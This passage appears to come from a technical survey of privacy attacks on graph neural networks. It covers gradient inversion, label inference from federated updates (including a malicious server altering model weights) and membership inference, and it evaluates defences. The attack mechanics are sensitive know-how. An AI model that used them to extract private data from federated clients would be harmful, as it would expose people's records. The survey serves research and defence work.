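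The learned weights in the first term may not be enough to separate two people. If the sums inside LeakyReLU are all positive, α_iv equals exp(y_v · a2) divided by a total that depends only on i. Two people who have met each other and share all their other contacts then get weights in the same ratio from everybody, so their first terms are proportional, and a test based on the first terms alone would reject both. The third term is zero in this case, because the c_vj for one node add up to zero. The second term usually separates the two people, since it depends on how far each person's vector lies from the averages that include it.

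In the triangle, this limits M to rank two for one head, which is still too low for three people. With a second head, the server can put two gradients side by side and get up to four independent directions, enough to expose all three. Drencheva and colleagues used two heads in their tests.

Ten people who have all met each other would need ten directions, so the extra terms alone cannot account for every case. The first term also gains rank when some sums inside LeakyReLU are positive and others negative, because the attention weights then no longer keep fixed ratios. This mix of signs is likely with random starting weights.

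### How often the attack succeeds

Drencheva and colleagues attacked two-layer models with 300 hidden units. The nodes were atoms in molecules (Tox21), papers (CiteSeer) or users of the social network Pokec. For the last two, each client held a sampled piece of the network with up to 40 nodes, and the model predicted its most common class. These are the shares of graphs that GRAIN rebuilt exactly, with all features and edges correct:

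| Dataset | GCN | GAT |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tox21 | 68% | 75% |
| CiteSeer | 20% | 61% |
| Pokec | 15% | 79% |

GRAIN did better against GAT than against GCN every time, by seven percentage points on molecules and by 41 and 64 points on the two networks. Social and citation networks contain many closed groups, whose members can easily have exactly the same contacts. This may be why GRAIN had less success with them than with molecules when attacking GCN. Its success against GCN also varied among molecules: it exactly rebuilt 36% of the graphs in Clintox and 38% in BBBP, a little over half its rate on Tox21.

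Gradient matching and TabLeak, an attack designed for tables, rebuilt no more than 3% of the graphs in any comparison, even when the attacker already had the true edges. Gradient matching did find many of the atoms in Tox21. Against GAT, it scored 96 out of 100 for how well the nodes' features matched, slightly above GRAIN's 93. When the score covered everything within two edges of each node, gradient matching got 7 and GRAIN got 90.

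The attack succeeds much less often on larger graphs. With GCN, across the three sets of molecules, it rebuilt 82% of molecules with up to 15 atoms, 44% of those with 16 to 25, and 5% of the larger ones. With GAT on Pokec, it rebuilt 17 of 20 graphs with 25 to 30 nodes, 5 of 20 with 30 to 40, and 5 of 40 larger graphs. Drencheva and colleagues attribute the drop to a 15-minute time limit for joining the neighbourhoods. An attacker with more time could therefore do better, so these figures don't show that large graphs are safe.

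Removing some of the attacker's advantages lowered the success rate but did not stop the attack. These tests used GAT on CiteSeer, where the starting point was 61%:

- Without the degree among the features, GRAIN had to try every possible degree, and it rebuilt 32% of the graphs.
- In a citation or social network, two nodes with identical features are almost certainly the same node, and GRAIN normally merges them. Without this shortcut it rebuilt 44%.

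On Tox21 with GCN, changing the depth to three or four layers or the width to 200 or 400 units lowered the rate from 68% to between 62% and 64%. Replacing ReLU with the smoother GELU lowered it to 61%. The width mattered only when it was close to the number of nodes. With 32 hidden units, the attack did as well as before on molecules of 16 to 25 atoms but rebuilt none with 26 or more.

GRAIN also works after the first round of training. On a pre-trained GCN, it rebuilt 49% of the Tox21 molecules exactly. Sinha and colleagues had used untrained weights in their main experiments, and earlier work on images had found trained models much harder to attack, so GRAIN's result is some of the clearest evidence that the risk continues during training.

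### Discrete and continuous features

GCN hides a person's features from gradient matching by blending them with those of their neighbours, but GRAIN can still recover them because it also uses a list of the values that each feature can take. Both attacks use the same kind of gradient. Gradient matching treats every feature as an arbitrary number and has to undo the blend, while GRAIN only needs to check whether a proposed person fits the gradient.

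If features can be any numbers, there is nothing to check them against. In the example, (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 1.5) is halfway between x1 and x2, so it lies in the span and passes the test, as does every other weighted sum. The gradient then restricts the three people's feature vectors to the span but doesn't identify any of them.

This still helps an attacker. Bouros and Liavas (2026), in *Gradient Inversion through Linear and Affine Subspace Constraints*, used the span to guide gradient matching on images. For a batch of ten images, the attack needs to find only ten coordinates within the span for each image, instead of thousands of pixel values. They also divided each set of weight gradients by its bias gradient, which adds the constraint that the coefficients of each combination sum to one. The reconstructions improved substantially in some settings, but the attack still had to search for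 the coordinates.

*SPEAR* (2024) recovers continuous inputs to fully connected layers exactly. It relies on ReLU, which sets about half the entries of the layer's output gradient to zero. The server can split G into two factors in infinitely many ways, but a wrong split will almost never produce so many zeros, so the attack searches for the one that does. *SPEAR++* (2025) makes the search practical for larger batches. In a GCN layer, G also equals ZᵀΔ, where Z holds the nodes' aggregates and Δ has the zeros. The method would therefore give the server the aggregates, but the server would still need the edges and an invertible Â to recover any node's features from them.

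Much private data is discrete enough to test. In the Chinese contact-tracing records, for example, age, gender and the number of infected contacts are all whole numbers or categories. Having few features would again protect people better, because with a dozen features and more than a dozen people in the graph, the span can fill the whole space, and then every candidate passes. A client who replaces age with a hundred yes-or-no entries, one for each year, loses some of that protection.

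### GraphDLG: edges first, then features

GraphDLG, the 2026 attack by Wei and colleagues, targets GCNs that classify whole graphs. It recovers the edges before the features, and it doesn't need a list of possible feature vectors.

The attack first divides the classifier's weight gradient by its bias gradient to get the graph's pooled vector. The attacker also runs other graphs through the same GCN to get their pooled vectors, and uses these examples to train a small network, the decoder, to turn a pooled vector back into an adjacency matrix. Since the attacker's graphs may differ from the client's, the training also penalises differences between the average pooled vectors of the two groups. The decoder then estimates the graph's edges from the client's pooled vector.

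The features then follow from a rule that Wei and colleagues prove for GCNs of any depth. With H_(k−1) as the input to layer k, G_k as the gradient of its weights and ⊙ for multiplying matching entries,

```
G_k  =  H_(k−1)ᵀ M_k
M_k  =  Â ( M_(k+1) W_(k+1)ᵀ ⊙ σ'_k )
```

The entries of σ'_k are the slopes of the activation function. An attacker who knows Â and the slopes can compute M for the last layer from the classifier's gradient, then solve the first equation for that layer's input. This input is the output of the layer below, so with ReLU it also gives that layer's slopes, which are 1 where the output is positive and 0 otherwise. Repeating these steps for each earlier layer recovers X.

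In the first layer, M also determines whether GRAIN's test works. The equation for X has a unique solution only if the rows of M are linearly independent, so a singular Â protects against this attack too. The layer also needs at least as many hidden units as the graph has nodes. Wei and colleagues used 16 units in their main tests, slightly fewer than the roughly 18 atoms in an average MUTAG molecule.

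The GraphDLG paper compares its attack with eight others, but not with GRAIN. The table shows GraphDLG's AUC for edges and the percentage of nodes whose type it got right, next to the best result from any of the other eight.

| Dataset | Edge AUC, GraphDLG | Edge AUC, best other | Node type, GraphDLG | Node type, best other |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MUTAG | 0.90 | 0.53 | 74% | 71% |
| PTC_MR | 0.89 | 0.57 | 73% | 70% |
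| AIDS | 0.77 | 0.55 | 62% | 54% |
| ENZYMES | 0.66 | 0.53 | 61% | 52% |
| PROTEINS | 0.66 | 0.53 | 62% | 49% |

The lead on edges is large, but much of it may come from the graphs the attacker used to train the decoder. When these came from a different real dataset, the AUC on MUTAG was still between 0.86 and 0.88. When they were randomly generated, it fell to between 0.58 and 0.62. Edge accuracy was 87.73% with all four kinds of random graph, about what an attacker would get by always predicting no bond.

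The AUC on MUTAG also stayed at 0.90 when a client averaged its gradient over 4, 8 or 16 graphs. Dividing the classifier's gradients then gives a blend of the graphs' pooled vectors, which should make each graph harder to rebuild. A decoder that had mostly learned what a typical molecule looks like would keep the AUC steady in this way. None of the eight other attacks just guesses the average of the attacker's graphs, so the comparison can't show how much the gradient adds.

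The feature results raise a similar doubt. On MUTAG, the error and the accuracy were identical to four digits whether the decoder had trained on molecules or on random graphs, although the rule takes the estimated edges as an input. One approximation may explain why the edges matter so little. The attacker has only the pooled vector, so the slopes in the last GCN layer are unknown, and Wei and colleagues set them all to 1. Every row in the brackets for that layer is then the same, so M has rank one and the equation determines only a single weighted sum over all the atoms. Standard solvers return the solution of smallest length, which gives every atom a multiple of the same vector and so the same type. Most atoms in organic molecules are carbon once hydrogen is left out, so calling every atom carbon would score well. The rule itself is exact, but these tests are weaker evidence that features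 leak than GRAIN's exact reconstructions.

### Pruning and noise

Wei and colleagues tried two common defences. In the first, the client deletes the smallest entries of the gradient before sending it. Feature recovery became noticeably worse only when the client deleted 99% of the entries, and edge recovery hardly changed.

In the second, the client adds random noise. They compared noise in the gradients, noise in the outputs of the GCN layers, and half the amount in each. The results for MUTAG at two noise levels, the variance of the noise, were:

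| Where the noise goes | Node type, level 0.1 | Edge AUC, level 0.1 | Node type, level 0.5 | Edge AUC, level 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No noise | 74% | 0.90 | 74% | 0.90 |
| Gradients | 37% | 0.89 | 21% | 0.83 |
| Layer outputs | 74% | 0.88 | 74% | 0.81 |
| Both | 45% | 0.85 | 21% | 0.83 |

Adding noise to the gradients protected the features, while adding it to the layer outputs protected the edges better. Wei and colleagues recommend combining the two. The AUC stayed above 0.8 even with the strongest noise, but if the decoder mostly reproduces typical molecules, part of that score would remain even if the client sent nothing.

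Drencheva and colleagues left defences against GRAIN to future work. Adding noise to the gradient should affect GRAIN's test directly, because random errors in every entry raise the gradient's rank until its span fills the whole space. An attacker can drop the weakest directions, as *DAGER* does to handle rounding errors, but this works only while the noise is small enough to tell the directions it adds from the real ones.

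## What gradients reveal about labels

Sinha and colleagues took the labels as known, and GRAIN tries each possible label. In contact tracing, however, the label may be the most private item in the graph. A server can often use the gradient of a model's last layer to work out how many of a client's nodes belong to each class. If the gradient comes from a single node, the server learns that node's label. The calculation is the same for GCN, GraphSAGE and GAT.

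### The last layer's gradient

The last layer gives node v a score s_vc for each class c, and softmax turns the scores into the posterior p_vc. Classifiers usually train on the *cross-entropy* loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class y:

```
L_v  =  −log p_vy  =  −s_vy + log Σ_k exp(s_vk)
```

The derivative of the second term with respect to s_vc is p_vc. The first term adds −1 for the correct class only, so

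```
∂L_v/∂s_vc  =  p_vc − y_vc      (y_vc is 1 if c is the correct class, otherwise 0)
```

The bias b_c is added to class c's score at every node. If the loss averages over n labelled nodes, of which n_c belong to class c, then

```
∂L/∂b_c  =  (1/n) Σ_v ( p_vc − y_vc )  =  (average prediction for c) − n_c/n
```

The bias gradient for a class is therefore the model's average predicted probability minus the class's share of the nodes. Suppose a client has 20 labelled nodes in four classes, and an untrained model gives every class a probability of 0.25:

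| Class | Nodes | Share | Average prediction | Bias gradient |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.15 |

The server subtracts the last column from 0.25 to get the shares, then multiplies by 20 to get the counts. It normally knows the number 20 because it gives more weight to clients with more data. Without that number, the server still learns the shares.

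The aggregates do not appear in this formula. They affect the predictions, but an untrained model predicts roughly equal probabilities whichever rule it uses. The weight gradient, by contrast, multiplies each node's term by its aggregate:

```
∂L/∂W[a,c]  =  (1/n) Σ_v z_v[a] ( p_vc − y_vc )
```

GAT has further terms for the attention weights, which vanish when W is zero. Take a one-layer model with all weights and biases at zero, and suppose that node 1 of the three-node graph is infected while nodes 2 and 3 are not. The gradients for the class "infected" are then:

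| Rule | Bias gradient | Weight gradient |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GCN | 0.17 | (0.11, 0.03) |
| GraphSAGE | 0.17 | (0.17, 0.33, 0.17, −0.17) |
| GAT | 0.17 | (0.17, 0.06) |

The bias gradient is 1/2 − 1/3 in every row. Gat and Sharif (2024) point out in *Harmful Bias* that the extra factor in the weight gradient can obscure that gradient's relation to the labels, and that its sign can flip if the layer's inputs are negative.

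### One node at a time

In *iDLG*, Zhao, Mopuri and Bilen (2020) derived a rule for finding the label from a single example's gradient. The derivative p_vc − y_vc is negative for the correct class and positive for all others, so its sign identifies the label. The rule also works on the weights of an ordinary last layer. Each column of the weight gradient is the layer's input multiplied by p_vc − y_vc, so the correct class's column points in the opposite direction to all the others.

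With only two classes, such as infected and not infected, the two columns always point in opposite directions, so their directions alone don't identify the label. To identify it, the server needs either the bias gradient or inputs known to be non-negative, such as ReLU outputs.

In 1,000 runs on each of three image datasets, the sign rule found the label every time, which made searching for it unnecessary. Gradient matching, which searches for the label and the image together, found the label in 79% to 90% of runs. In later experiments in *Towards Eliminating Hard Label Constraints in Gradient Inversion Attacks*, the rule's accuracy was sometimes below 100%. The rule also assumes that each label puts all its weight on one class. Some developers spread a little of that weight over the other classes, and a wrong class can then have a negative derivative too.

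A server that has a separate gradient for each node can apply the rule to GCN, GraphSAGE or GAT, using the bias gradient. But Zhao and colleagues note that the rule needs a gradient for every example, and clients normally average over many. In the 20-node case, the four nodes in class 2 each contribute −0.75 to that class's sum and the other 16 each contribute 0.25, so the total is positive. A negative entry therefore proves that a class is present, but a class with a positive entry may be present too.

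*See through Gradients* (2021) extended label recovery to batches in which no label repeats. That condition is plausible for a few photographs drawn from 1,000 classes, but not for a citation network with seven subjects or a contact graph with two test results. *Towards General Deep Leakage in Federated Learning* (2021) handled repeated labels by estimating the number of examples in each class from sums of the last layer's weight gradients.

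### After training begins

The server doesn't know the client's average predictions, and they stop being uniform as the model learns. If the model gives the correct class a probability of 0.8 and splits the remaining 0.2 evenly among the other three classes, the bias gradient for the same 20 nodes shrinks to (−0.067, 0.013, 0.013, 0.040). A server that assumed average predictions of 0.25 would then infer about 6.3, 4.7, 4.7 and 4.2 nodes instead of 10, 4, 4 and 2.

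Gat and Sharif correct for this by estimating v_c, the model's average confidence when it correctly predicts class c. They approximate the gradient as −(n_c/n)(1 − v_c), which ignores the probability the model assigns to c for nodes of other classes. That probability is small in the two image datasets they used, which have 100 and 1,000 classes. It is not small in the four-class example, and the approximation gives −0.02 for class 4 instead of the true value, 0.04.

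*Inferring Class-Label Distribution in Federated Learning* (Ramakrishna and Dán, 2022) accounts for all the classes. One of its methods runs *auxiliary data*, labelled examples similar to the client's, through the model to measure its average prediction for each class. The server then has one linear equation per class and solves them for the shares. In the example, accurate averages would recover exactly 10, 4, 4 and 2.

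In a simulation, ten clients each made five passes through their data before reporting. On images with ten classes, the squared error of this method fell from 0.70 after one round to 0.02 after 20. On handwritten digits it fell only from 0.87 to 0.45. The inference is provably exact, without auxiliary data, if the last layer's weights start at zero and the client takes one step on its full data. Any layers may come before the last one, so the proof also covers the three GNNs.

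Auxiliary data can mislead an attacker even when the classes match. *Federated Art Chase* (2026) describes an attacker who averages a sketch classifier's gradients on 96 public sketches per class. The model classifies most of those sketches correctly, so their gradients are small. A few private sketches that the model confidently misclassifies dominate the real gradient, so it may look quite different from the attacker's averages.

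As a defence, Ramakrishna and Dán had clients repeat examples from the rarer class until both classes were equally common. Every attack they tried then estimated that each class made up half the examples, whatever the original proportions. A client could do the same with nodes, without changing the graph, by giving rarer labels more weight in the loss. But repetition can't hide that a client has no nodes in some class.

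### Learning to read the updates

Fed-Listing, a 2026 attack on federated GNNs, trains a neural network to predict a client's class proportions from its updates. The attacker is an honest-but-curious server with auxiliary data, which in the main tests was 20% of the original dataset. The attack has three stages:

1. The server simulates federations of its own, known as *shadow* federations, whose clients have class proportions that it chooses.
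2. It records how each simulated client's last layer changes in every round and trains the network to predict the proportions from these records.
3. It feeds the real clients' updates to the trained network.

The real federation had ten clients, which trained a two-layer GNN for 50 rounds using Adam, a common training method. Adam rescales every entry of the gradient, so a server cannot recover the gradient just by dividing the update by the step size. This is one reason to learn the relation between updates and labels instead of calculating it.

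The researchers scored the predictions by *cosine similarity*, which is 1 when the predicted and true proportions match. Inaccurate guesses can still score high. For a client with 10, 4, 4 and 2 nodes in its classes, guessing five nodes in each class scores 0.86. The table gives Fed-Listing's score against GCN, then the score for random guessing.

| Labels held by a client | Cora | PubMed | Citeseer | Amazon Computers |
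| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal shares of every class | 0.973, 0.918 | 0.982, 0.948 | 0.985, 0.943 | 0.903, 0.852 |
| Random split | 0.971, 0.888 | 0.994, 0.821 | 0.993, 0.918 | 0.966, 0.493 |
| One class missing | 0.971, 0.888 | 0.968, 0.918 | 0.902, 0.800 | 0.858, 0.068 |
| One class dominant | 0.704, 0.766 | 0.812, 0.188 | 0.559, 0.304 | 0.361, 0.069 |
| One class only | 0.778, 0.223 | 0.683, 0.842 | 0.391, 0.450 | 0.771, 0.344 |

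Fed-Listing beat random guessing in 17 of the 20 cases. It did worse on Cora when one class dominated, and on PubMed and Citeseer when each client had only one class. However, random guesses are an erratic baseline. Always answering "equal shares" would score a perfect 1 in the first row, higher than Fed-Listing, but only 0.58 for one-class clients on PubMed, lower than Fed-Listing.

The scores also seem unstable. For Cora, the "random split" and "one class missing" rows are identical on all three measures, both for the attack and for guessing. A second table in the same study gives 0.791 when one class is missing and 0.410 when only one is present, compared with 0.971 and 0.778 in the first table.

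The one-class failures are surprising, because those clients' labels should be the easiest to infer. If all of a client's nodes belong to one class, the bias gradient is negative for that class and positive for every other, so the sign rule identifies the class directly. Using all layers instead of only the last one raised the one-class score on Cora from 0.410 to 0.917, so the failures are at least partly due to how the attack uses the updates, and they don't show that such clients are safe.

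Performance also depended on the auxiliary data. When randomly generated graphs replaced real ones, the score for the random split on Cora fell to 0.884, about the same as guessing.

The researchers report similar overall results for GraphSAGE and for GIN, a model that sums neighbours' vectors instead of averaging them. But on uneven splits, the lead over the baselines was narrow, and Decaf, an earlier attack designed for images, sometimes did better. The researchers did not test GAT.

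They tried three defences, using GCN on Cora:

- *Differential privacy* is a guarantee, obtained by adding noise, that one person's data can change the result's distribution only slightly. The attack generally did worse as the guarantee became stricter, but so did the model.
- Plain noise in the gradients stopped the attack only at high levels. The model's accuracy was 70% at the lowest noise level and 47% at the highest.
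- Compression, in which clients send only the largest entries of the gradient, worked best when they sent about half.

The researchers conclude that these defences barely weaken the attack unless they badly damage the model, but compression appears to have worked better than that. The *Jensen–Shannon divergence*, a distance between distributions that is 0 for a perfect prediction, rose to 0.118 when clients sent half the entries. On the random split, it was 0.002 without a defence and 0.007 for guessing. If the defence test used the same split, compression made the attack less accurate than guessing.

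### When the server alters the model

A server that is willing to break the protocol can do much better. Cheng, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *EC-LDA*, start from the formula in *Towards General Deep Leakage in Federated Learning*, which adds up each class's weight gradients in the last layer. If I_v is the sum of the entries in node v's final representation, the total for class c is

```
(1/n) Σ_v I_v ( p_vc − y_vc )
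```

If every node had the same I_v, the server could divide by it to get the bias gradient. But I_v varies between nodes, and the error grows with its variance. Cheng and colleagues found that this variance rose as they increased the number of GCN layers from one to three, even though aggregation alone makes nodes more alike.

The server therefore makes the representations alike. It saves a copy of the model, scales down all the weights until their overall norm is at most 0.01, and sends this model to the clients. With weights this small, every node's representation is close to the same vector and the predictions are nearly uniform. The server estimates the remaining unknowns by running random data through the model, and calculates the label proportions from the clients' updates. It then restores the saved copy, so the attack takes one round of training.

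The cosine similarity was at least 0.999 on six datasets with GCN, GraphSAGE and GAT, even though clients made five passes through their data. EC-LDA scored at least 0.998 in all 20 cases when the Fed-Listing tests used it as a comparison on GCN. Cheng and colleagues also report perfect scores when the model predicts edges, where the attack is meant to reveal how dense a graph is. But they gave every client equal numbers of real and false edges, so the right answer was always one half, and guessing one half every time would have scored just as well.

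The same experiments included iLRG, an attack developed for images that does not modify the model. Its average similarity over the six datasets was 0.56 for GCN, 0.52 for GAT and 0.48 for GraphSAGE, which had the lowest score on every dataset. GraphSAGE's gradients reveal far more than GCN's about node features, but here they revealed slightly less about labels. The gaps are small, and they disappear when the server can change the weights.

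Differential privacy helped against EC-LDA only when the noise was added to the labels. The server then recovered the noisy label proportions accurately but the real ones poorly. Noise in the gradients made almost no difference, which Cheng and colleagues attribute to positive and negative errors partly cancelling in the summation.

They acknowledge that clients might notice the shrunken model. *Breaking Secure Aggregation* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2024) describes a less noticeable change that also defeats *secure aggregation*, a form of encryption that lets the server see only the sum of the clients' gradients. The server sets the weights of one normalisation layer to zero and its biases to a constant that differs for each client. Every example from a client then produces the same known input to the last layer, so the server knows the predictions exactly. Because these inputs differ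 between clients, the server can also solve linear equations to recover each client's bias gradient from the sum.

In tests on five image datasets, the attack recovered every client's label counts with 100% accuracy. In the two networks where Wang and colleagues counted the changes, the server altered only 128 parameters, and the resulting gradients had a cosine similarity of about 0.97 to 0.98 with normal ones. They didn't test graphs, but a GNN layer with zero weights also outputs its bias at every node, regardless of the edges, so the method should work on GCN, GraphSAGE and GAT.

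## What outputs reveal about who was in the training set

An attacker who never sees a gradient can still query the trained model and examine its posteriors. A model usually fits its training nodes more closely than other nodes, so its posteriors for them tend to be more confident. Membership inference uses this difference to guess which nodes were in the training set. Studies have reached different conclusions about which aggregation rule best protects against it, and their results depend on which edges the attacker sends with a query and how the developer chose the training nodes.

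### Training a copy

The simplest attack looks only at the model's confidence. *Quantifying Privacy Leakage in Graph Embedding* tried this on GraphSAGE in 2020 and guessed membership with 78% accuracy on Cora, 64% on Citeseer and 61% on Pubmed. The usual method trains a copy of the target model, known as a *shadow model*, to learn what members' posteriors look like:

1. The attacker obtains a graph similar to the private one, splits its nodes into two groups and trains the shadow model on one group.
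2. The attacker queries the shadow model with every node. Since the attacker chose the split, they know which posteriors belong to members, and they train a classifier, the *attack model*, to tell the two kinds apart.
3. The attacker queries the target model about a person and gives the posterior to the attack model, which predicts whether that person was a member.

Suppose the shadow model typically returns (0.97, 0.02, 0.01) for members and (0.70, 0.20, 0.10) for everyone else. If the target model returns (0.95, 0.03, 0.02) for a person, the attack model will probably label them a member.

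The attacker's copy of the target, called a shadow model, can differ from it in both training data and architecture. Olatunji and colleagues attacked models trained on Cora using a shadow model trained on CiteSeer, a different citation network. Precision stayed about the same, but the attack found 13% to 16% fewer members for GCN and GAT. They also found that a GCN usually works as the shadow model whatever the target's architecture.

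### The first comparison of aggregation rules

Olatunji and colleagues compared GCN, GraphSAGE, GAT and SGC (a simplified GCN without the nonlinear function between layers) in two settings. In the connected setting, the attacker has the whole graph, including edges between members and non-members, but doesn't know which part the model trained on. In the disconnected setting, no edges join the two groups, so the attacker can send each member's exact training neighbourhood with the query.

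GAT was the most robust overall. In the connected setting, the attack did 9% worse against GAT than against GCN on Cora, and 32% worse on a larger graph from the photo site Flickr. GraphSAGE was about as exposed as GCN on the three citation networks but less exposed on Flickr, which is denser.

The four models differed most on Reddit, where training nodes had about 70 neighbours each even in the disconnected setting. The attack's precision was 0.81 against GCN and 0.74 against SGC. Its AUC was close to 0.5 against GAT and GraphSAGE. On CiteSeer, where training nodes in that setting had 0.4 neighbours on average, all four models were similarly vulnerable to the attack. With so few neighbours, the choice of aggregation rule has little effect.

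Olatunji and colleagues suggest that GAT is robust because its learned weights replace the real graph with a distorted one, shaped by the labels, so the trained model encodes less of the real edges. They suggest that GraphSAGE is robust because its sampling hides part of the graph during training.

They tested the second idea by reducing the sample sizes from 25 and 10 neighbours to 5 and 5, and the attack's AUC fell on both Cora and Flickr. They did not test attention in isolation, which would take a GAT that weights all neighbours equally, like the control that Veličković and colleagues built. GAT's robustness could therefore also come from its other differences from GCN, such as its multiple heads.

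The attack tended to make the same prediction for a node as for its neighbours. It missed many members when used against GAT, and against GraphSAGE it wrongly labelled non-members as members when they were connected to members.

### Queries without neighbours

A second study from the same year found no clear advantage for GAT. In *Node-Level Membership Inference Attacks Against Graph Neural Networks*, He, Wen and colleagues (2021) tested GraphSAGE, GAT and GIN, but not GCN. They queried each model with only a node's own features, then with its two-hop neighbourhood (all nodes within two edges, with their features). Half of the nodes were in the training set, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The table gives the attack's accuracy on three citation networks and Lastfm, a social network of music listeners.

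| Dataset | Features only, GraphSAGE | Features only, GAT | Two-hop, GraphSAGE | Two-hop, GAT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cora | 0.754 | 0.757 | 0.671 | 0.662 |
| Citeseer | 0.791 | 0.798 | 0.700 | 0.691 |
| Cora-full | 0.754 | 0.728 | 0.723 | 0.639 |
| Lastfm | 0.686 | 0.658 | 0.637 | 0.602 |

On Cora and Citeseer, the attack's accuracy against GraphSAGE and GAT was within one percentage point for both kinds of query. On the two larger graphs, GAT was less exposed, by up to eight points. GIN, which has no attention, was less exposed than GAT on all four datasets when the query included the neighbourhood. On Cora, for example, the attack's accuracy was 0.601 against GIN and 0.662 against GAT. A model can therefore be more robust than GraphSAGE without using attention.

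The features-only query revealed more in every case, even though the models classify nodes better when they have the neighbourhood. He and colleagues traced this to false positives. The attack identified members about equally well with either query, but it mistook more non-members for members with the two-hop query. The researchers suggest that a non-member's neighbourhood may contain members, whose data enter the non-member's aggregate.

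An attacker who has a node's neighbourhood can query the model both with it and with the node's features alone. Combining the two posteriors raised the attack's accuracy against GAT on Citeseer from 0.798 with features alone to 0.825.

### Which people are most exposed

Within a single model, some nodes are easier to identify than others. He and colleagues divided the nodes into groups and measured the attack on GraphSAGE for each:

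- On Cora, the features-only attack had an AUC of 0.849 for the quarter of nodes with the fewest neighbours and 0.775 for the quarter with the most.
- On Cora-full, the AUC rose from 0.799 for nodes in sparse two-hop neighbourhoods to 0.867 for those in dense ones. A neighbourhood's density is the share of its possible edges that exist.
- On Citeseer, the AUC of the two-hop attack rose from 0.657 to 0.829 as nodes' features became more similar to those of the people around them.

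He et al. argue that a node with many neighbours contributes less to its own aggregate, so the model memorises less about it. In a dense neighbourhood, the node's data enter many other aggregates during training, so the model memorises more about it. The effects of degree and density are compatible because a person can have few contacts who all know each other. For example, someone may have met only the other members of their household.

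### How the developer chose the training nodes

Khosla returned to the comparison in 2026 with GCN, GAT and a version of GraphSAGE that used all of each node's neighbours instead of a sample. She varied how she drew the training graph from a larger one. Random sampling picks nodes independently and keeps the edges between them. *Snowball sampling* starts from a few nodes and repeatedly adds some of their neighbours.

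Khosla also varied which edges the attacker included in the query: all of them, none, or only those within the training group or within the test group. She trained the attack model on the true membership of some of the nodes, which few real attackers would know. Her aim was to compare conditions, and the edge settings ranked in mostly the same order however many memberships she revealed.

The measure is *membership advantage*, the share of members the attack flags minus the share of non-members it flags, at the best threshold. An attack that flags 75% of members and 25% of non-members has an advantage of 0.5, and guessing has an advantage of 0. These are the results for Cora when half the nodes were in the training set and the attacker knew half of the memberships:

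| Sampling | Edges in the query | GCN | GraphSAGE | GAT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random | No crossing edges | 0.30 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Random | All | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.14 |
| Random | None | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Snowball | No crossing edges | 0.41 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Snowball | All | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| Snowball | None | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.25 |

The ranking of the models depends on which edges the query includes. GAT leaked the least when the query had no edges, but far more than GCN when the query left out crossing edges. GraphSAGE leaked the most when the query included all edges, and it also did so in all of Khosla's tests on Cora and on Chameleon, the network of Wikipedia pages where neighbours rarely share a label. On Chameleon, with random sampling and half the nodes in training, the advantage was 0.59 for GraphSAGE and 0.15 for both GCN and GAT.

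PubMed was an exception. With snowball sampling and a tenth of the nodes in training, GCN leaked more than GraphSAGE (0.35 against 0.24) when the query had all edges.

Khosla suspects that GraphSAGE leaks more because it keeps a node's own vector separate from its neighbours' data, as it also does in its gradients. A member's own data then still affect the posterior when the query includes neighbours from outside the training set.

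Khosla's results seem to contradict the 2021 finding that GraphSAGE is safer on dense graphs, but the 2021 model sampled its neighbours and hers did not. Together with the earlier test of smaller samples, this suggests that the protection came from sampling, and not from how GraphSAGE combines the vectors.

Snowball sampling usually led to more leakage than random sampling. Khosla suggests this is probably because snowball sampling concentrates the training graph in a few regions, so the model sees similar neighbourhoods repeatedly and its behaviour differs more on the rest of the graph.

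### Why the accuracy gap is a poor guide

Developers often judge membership risk by *overfitting*, measured as the gap between a model's training and test accuracy. He and colleagues found that this gap closely tracked the attack's success. On Lastfm, GraphSAGE's gap was 0.16 and the two-hop attack's accuracy was 0.637, while on Citeseer the gap was 0.26 and the accuracy was 0.700.

When the edges in the query change, a larger gap between training and test accuracy does not always mean a higher membership advantage. In one of Khosla's tests, a GCN trained on a tenth of Cora was 21% less accurate on test nodes than on training nodes when the query had no crossing edges. With no edges at all, the drop was 37%, but the membership advantage fell from 0.86 to 0.73. The gap also doesn't reliably rank models by membership advantage. In the first row of the table above, GCN and GraphSAGE had gaps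 of 20% and 22%, but advantages of 0.30 and 0.51.

Olatunji and colleagues had tested this more directly by deliberately overfitting all four models on Flickr. The attack became less successful against every model except GAT:

| Model | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Attack precision | Attack recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GCN | 0.70 | 0.13 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| GraphSAGE | 0.90 | 0.24 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
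| GAT | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| SGC | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.62 | 0.59 |

GraphSAGE had the largest gap between training and test accuracy but the lowest attack precision, while GAT had the smallest gap and the highest precision, although its test accuracy varied widely between runs. The overfitted GCN and SGC were highly confident about most nodes, whether or not they had trained on them, so confidence no longer distinguished members of the training set. The accuracy gap measures only whether predictions are correct, so a model that is confidently wrong about nodes outside its training set can have a large gap while its outputs give an attacker little evidence of membership.

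### What an audit can and cannot prove

Auditors also use membership inference to test claims that a model is differentially private. Differential privacy limits the advantage of any such attack, so an attack that exceeds the limit shows that the claim is false.

This reasoning requires members and non-members to be *exchangeable*, meaning that swapping a member with a non-member doesn't change the probability of the data. The data alone then contain no information about who was a member, so any success in identifying members must come from the model. Khosla proves that exchangeability can fail in inductive training, because a member's neighbourhood depends on who else is in the training set.

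For example, suppose a researcher randomly picks nodes 1 and 2 of the three-node graph for training. Node 1's training record then contains its own features and one neighbour, node 2. If node 3 replaces node 2, the training set consists of nodes 1 and 3, but node 1's record still lists node 2 as a neighbour. No random draw could produce that combination, so the swap changes the probability from positive to zero.

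Snowball sampling can reveal membership without any model. If tracing starts with one person and reaches another who is linked to the first only through a third, the third person must also be in the sample. In transductive training, the whole graph is present regardless of which nodes have labels. Exchangeability holds if the developer picks the labelled nodes at random, but not if they use snowball sampling.

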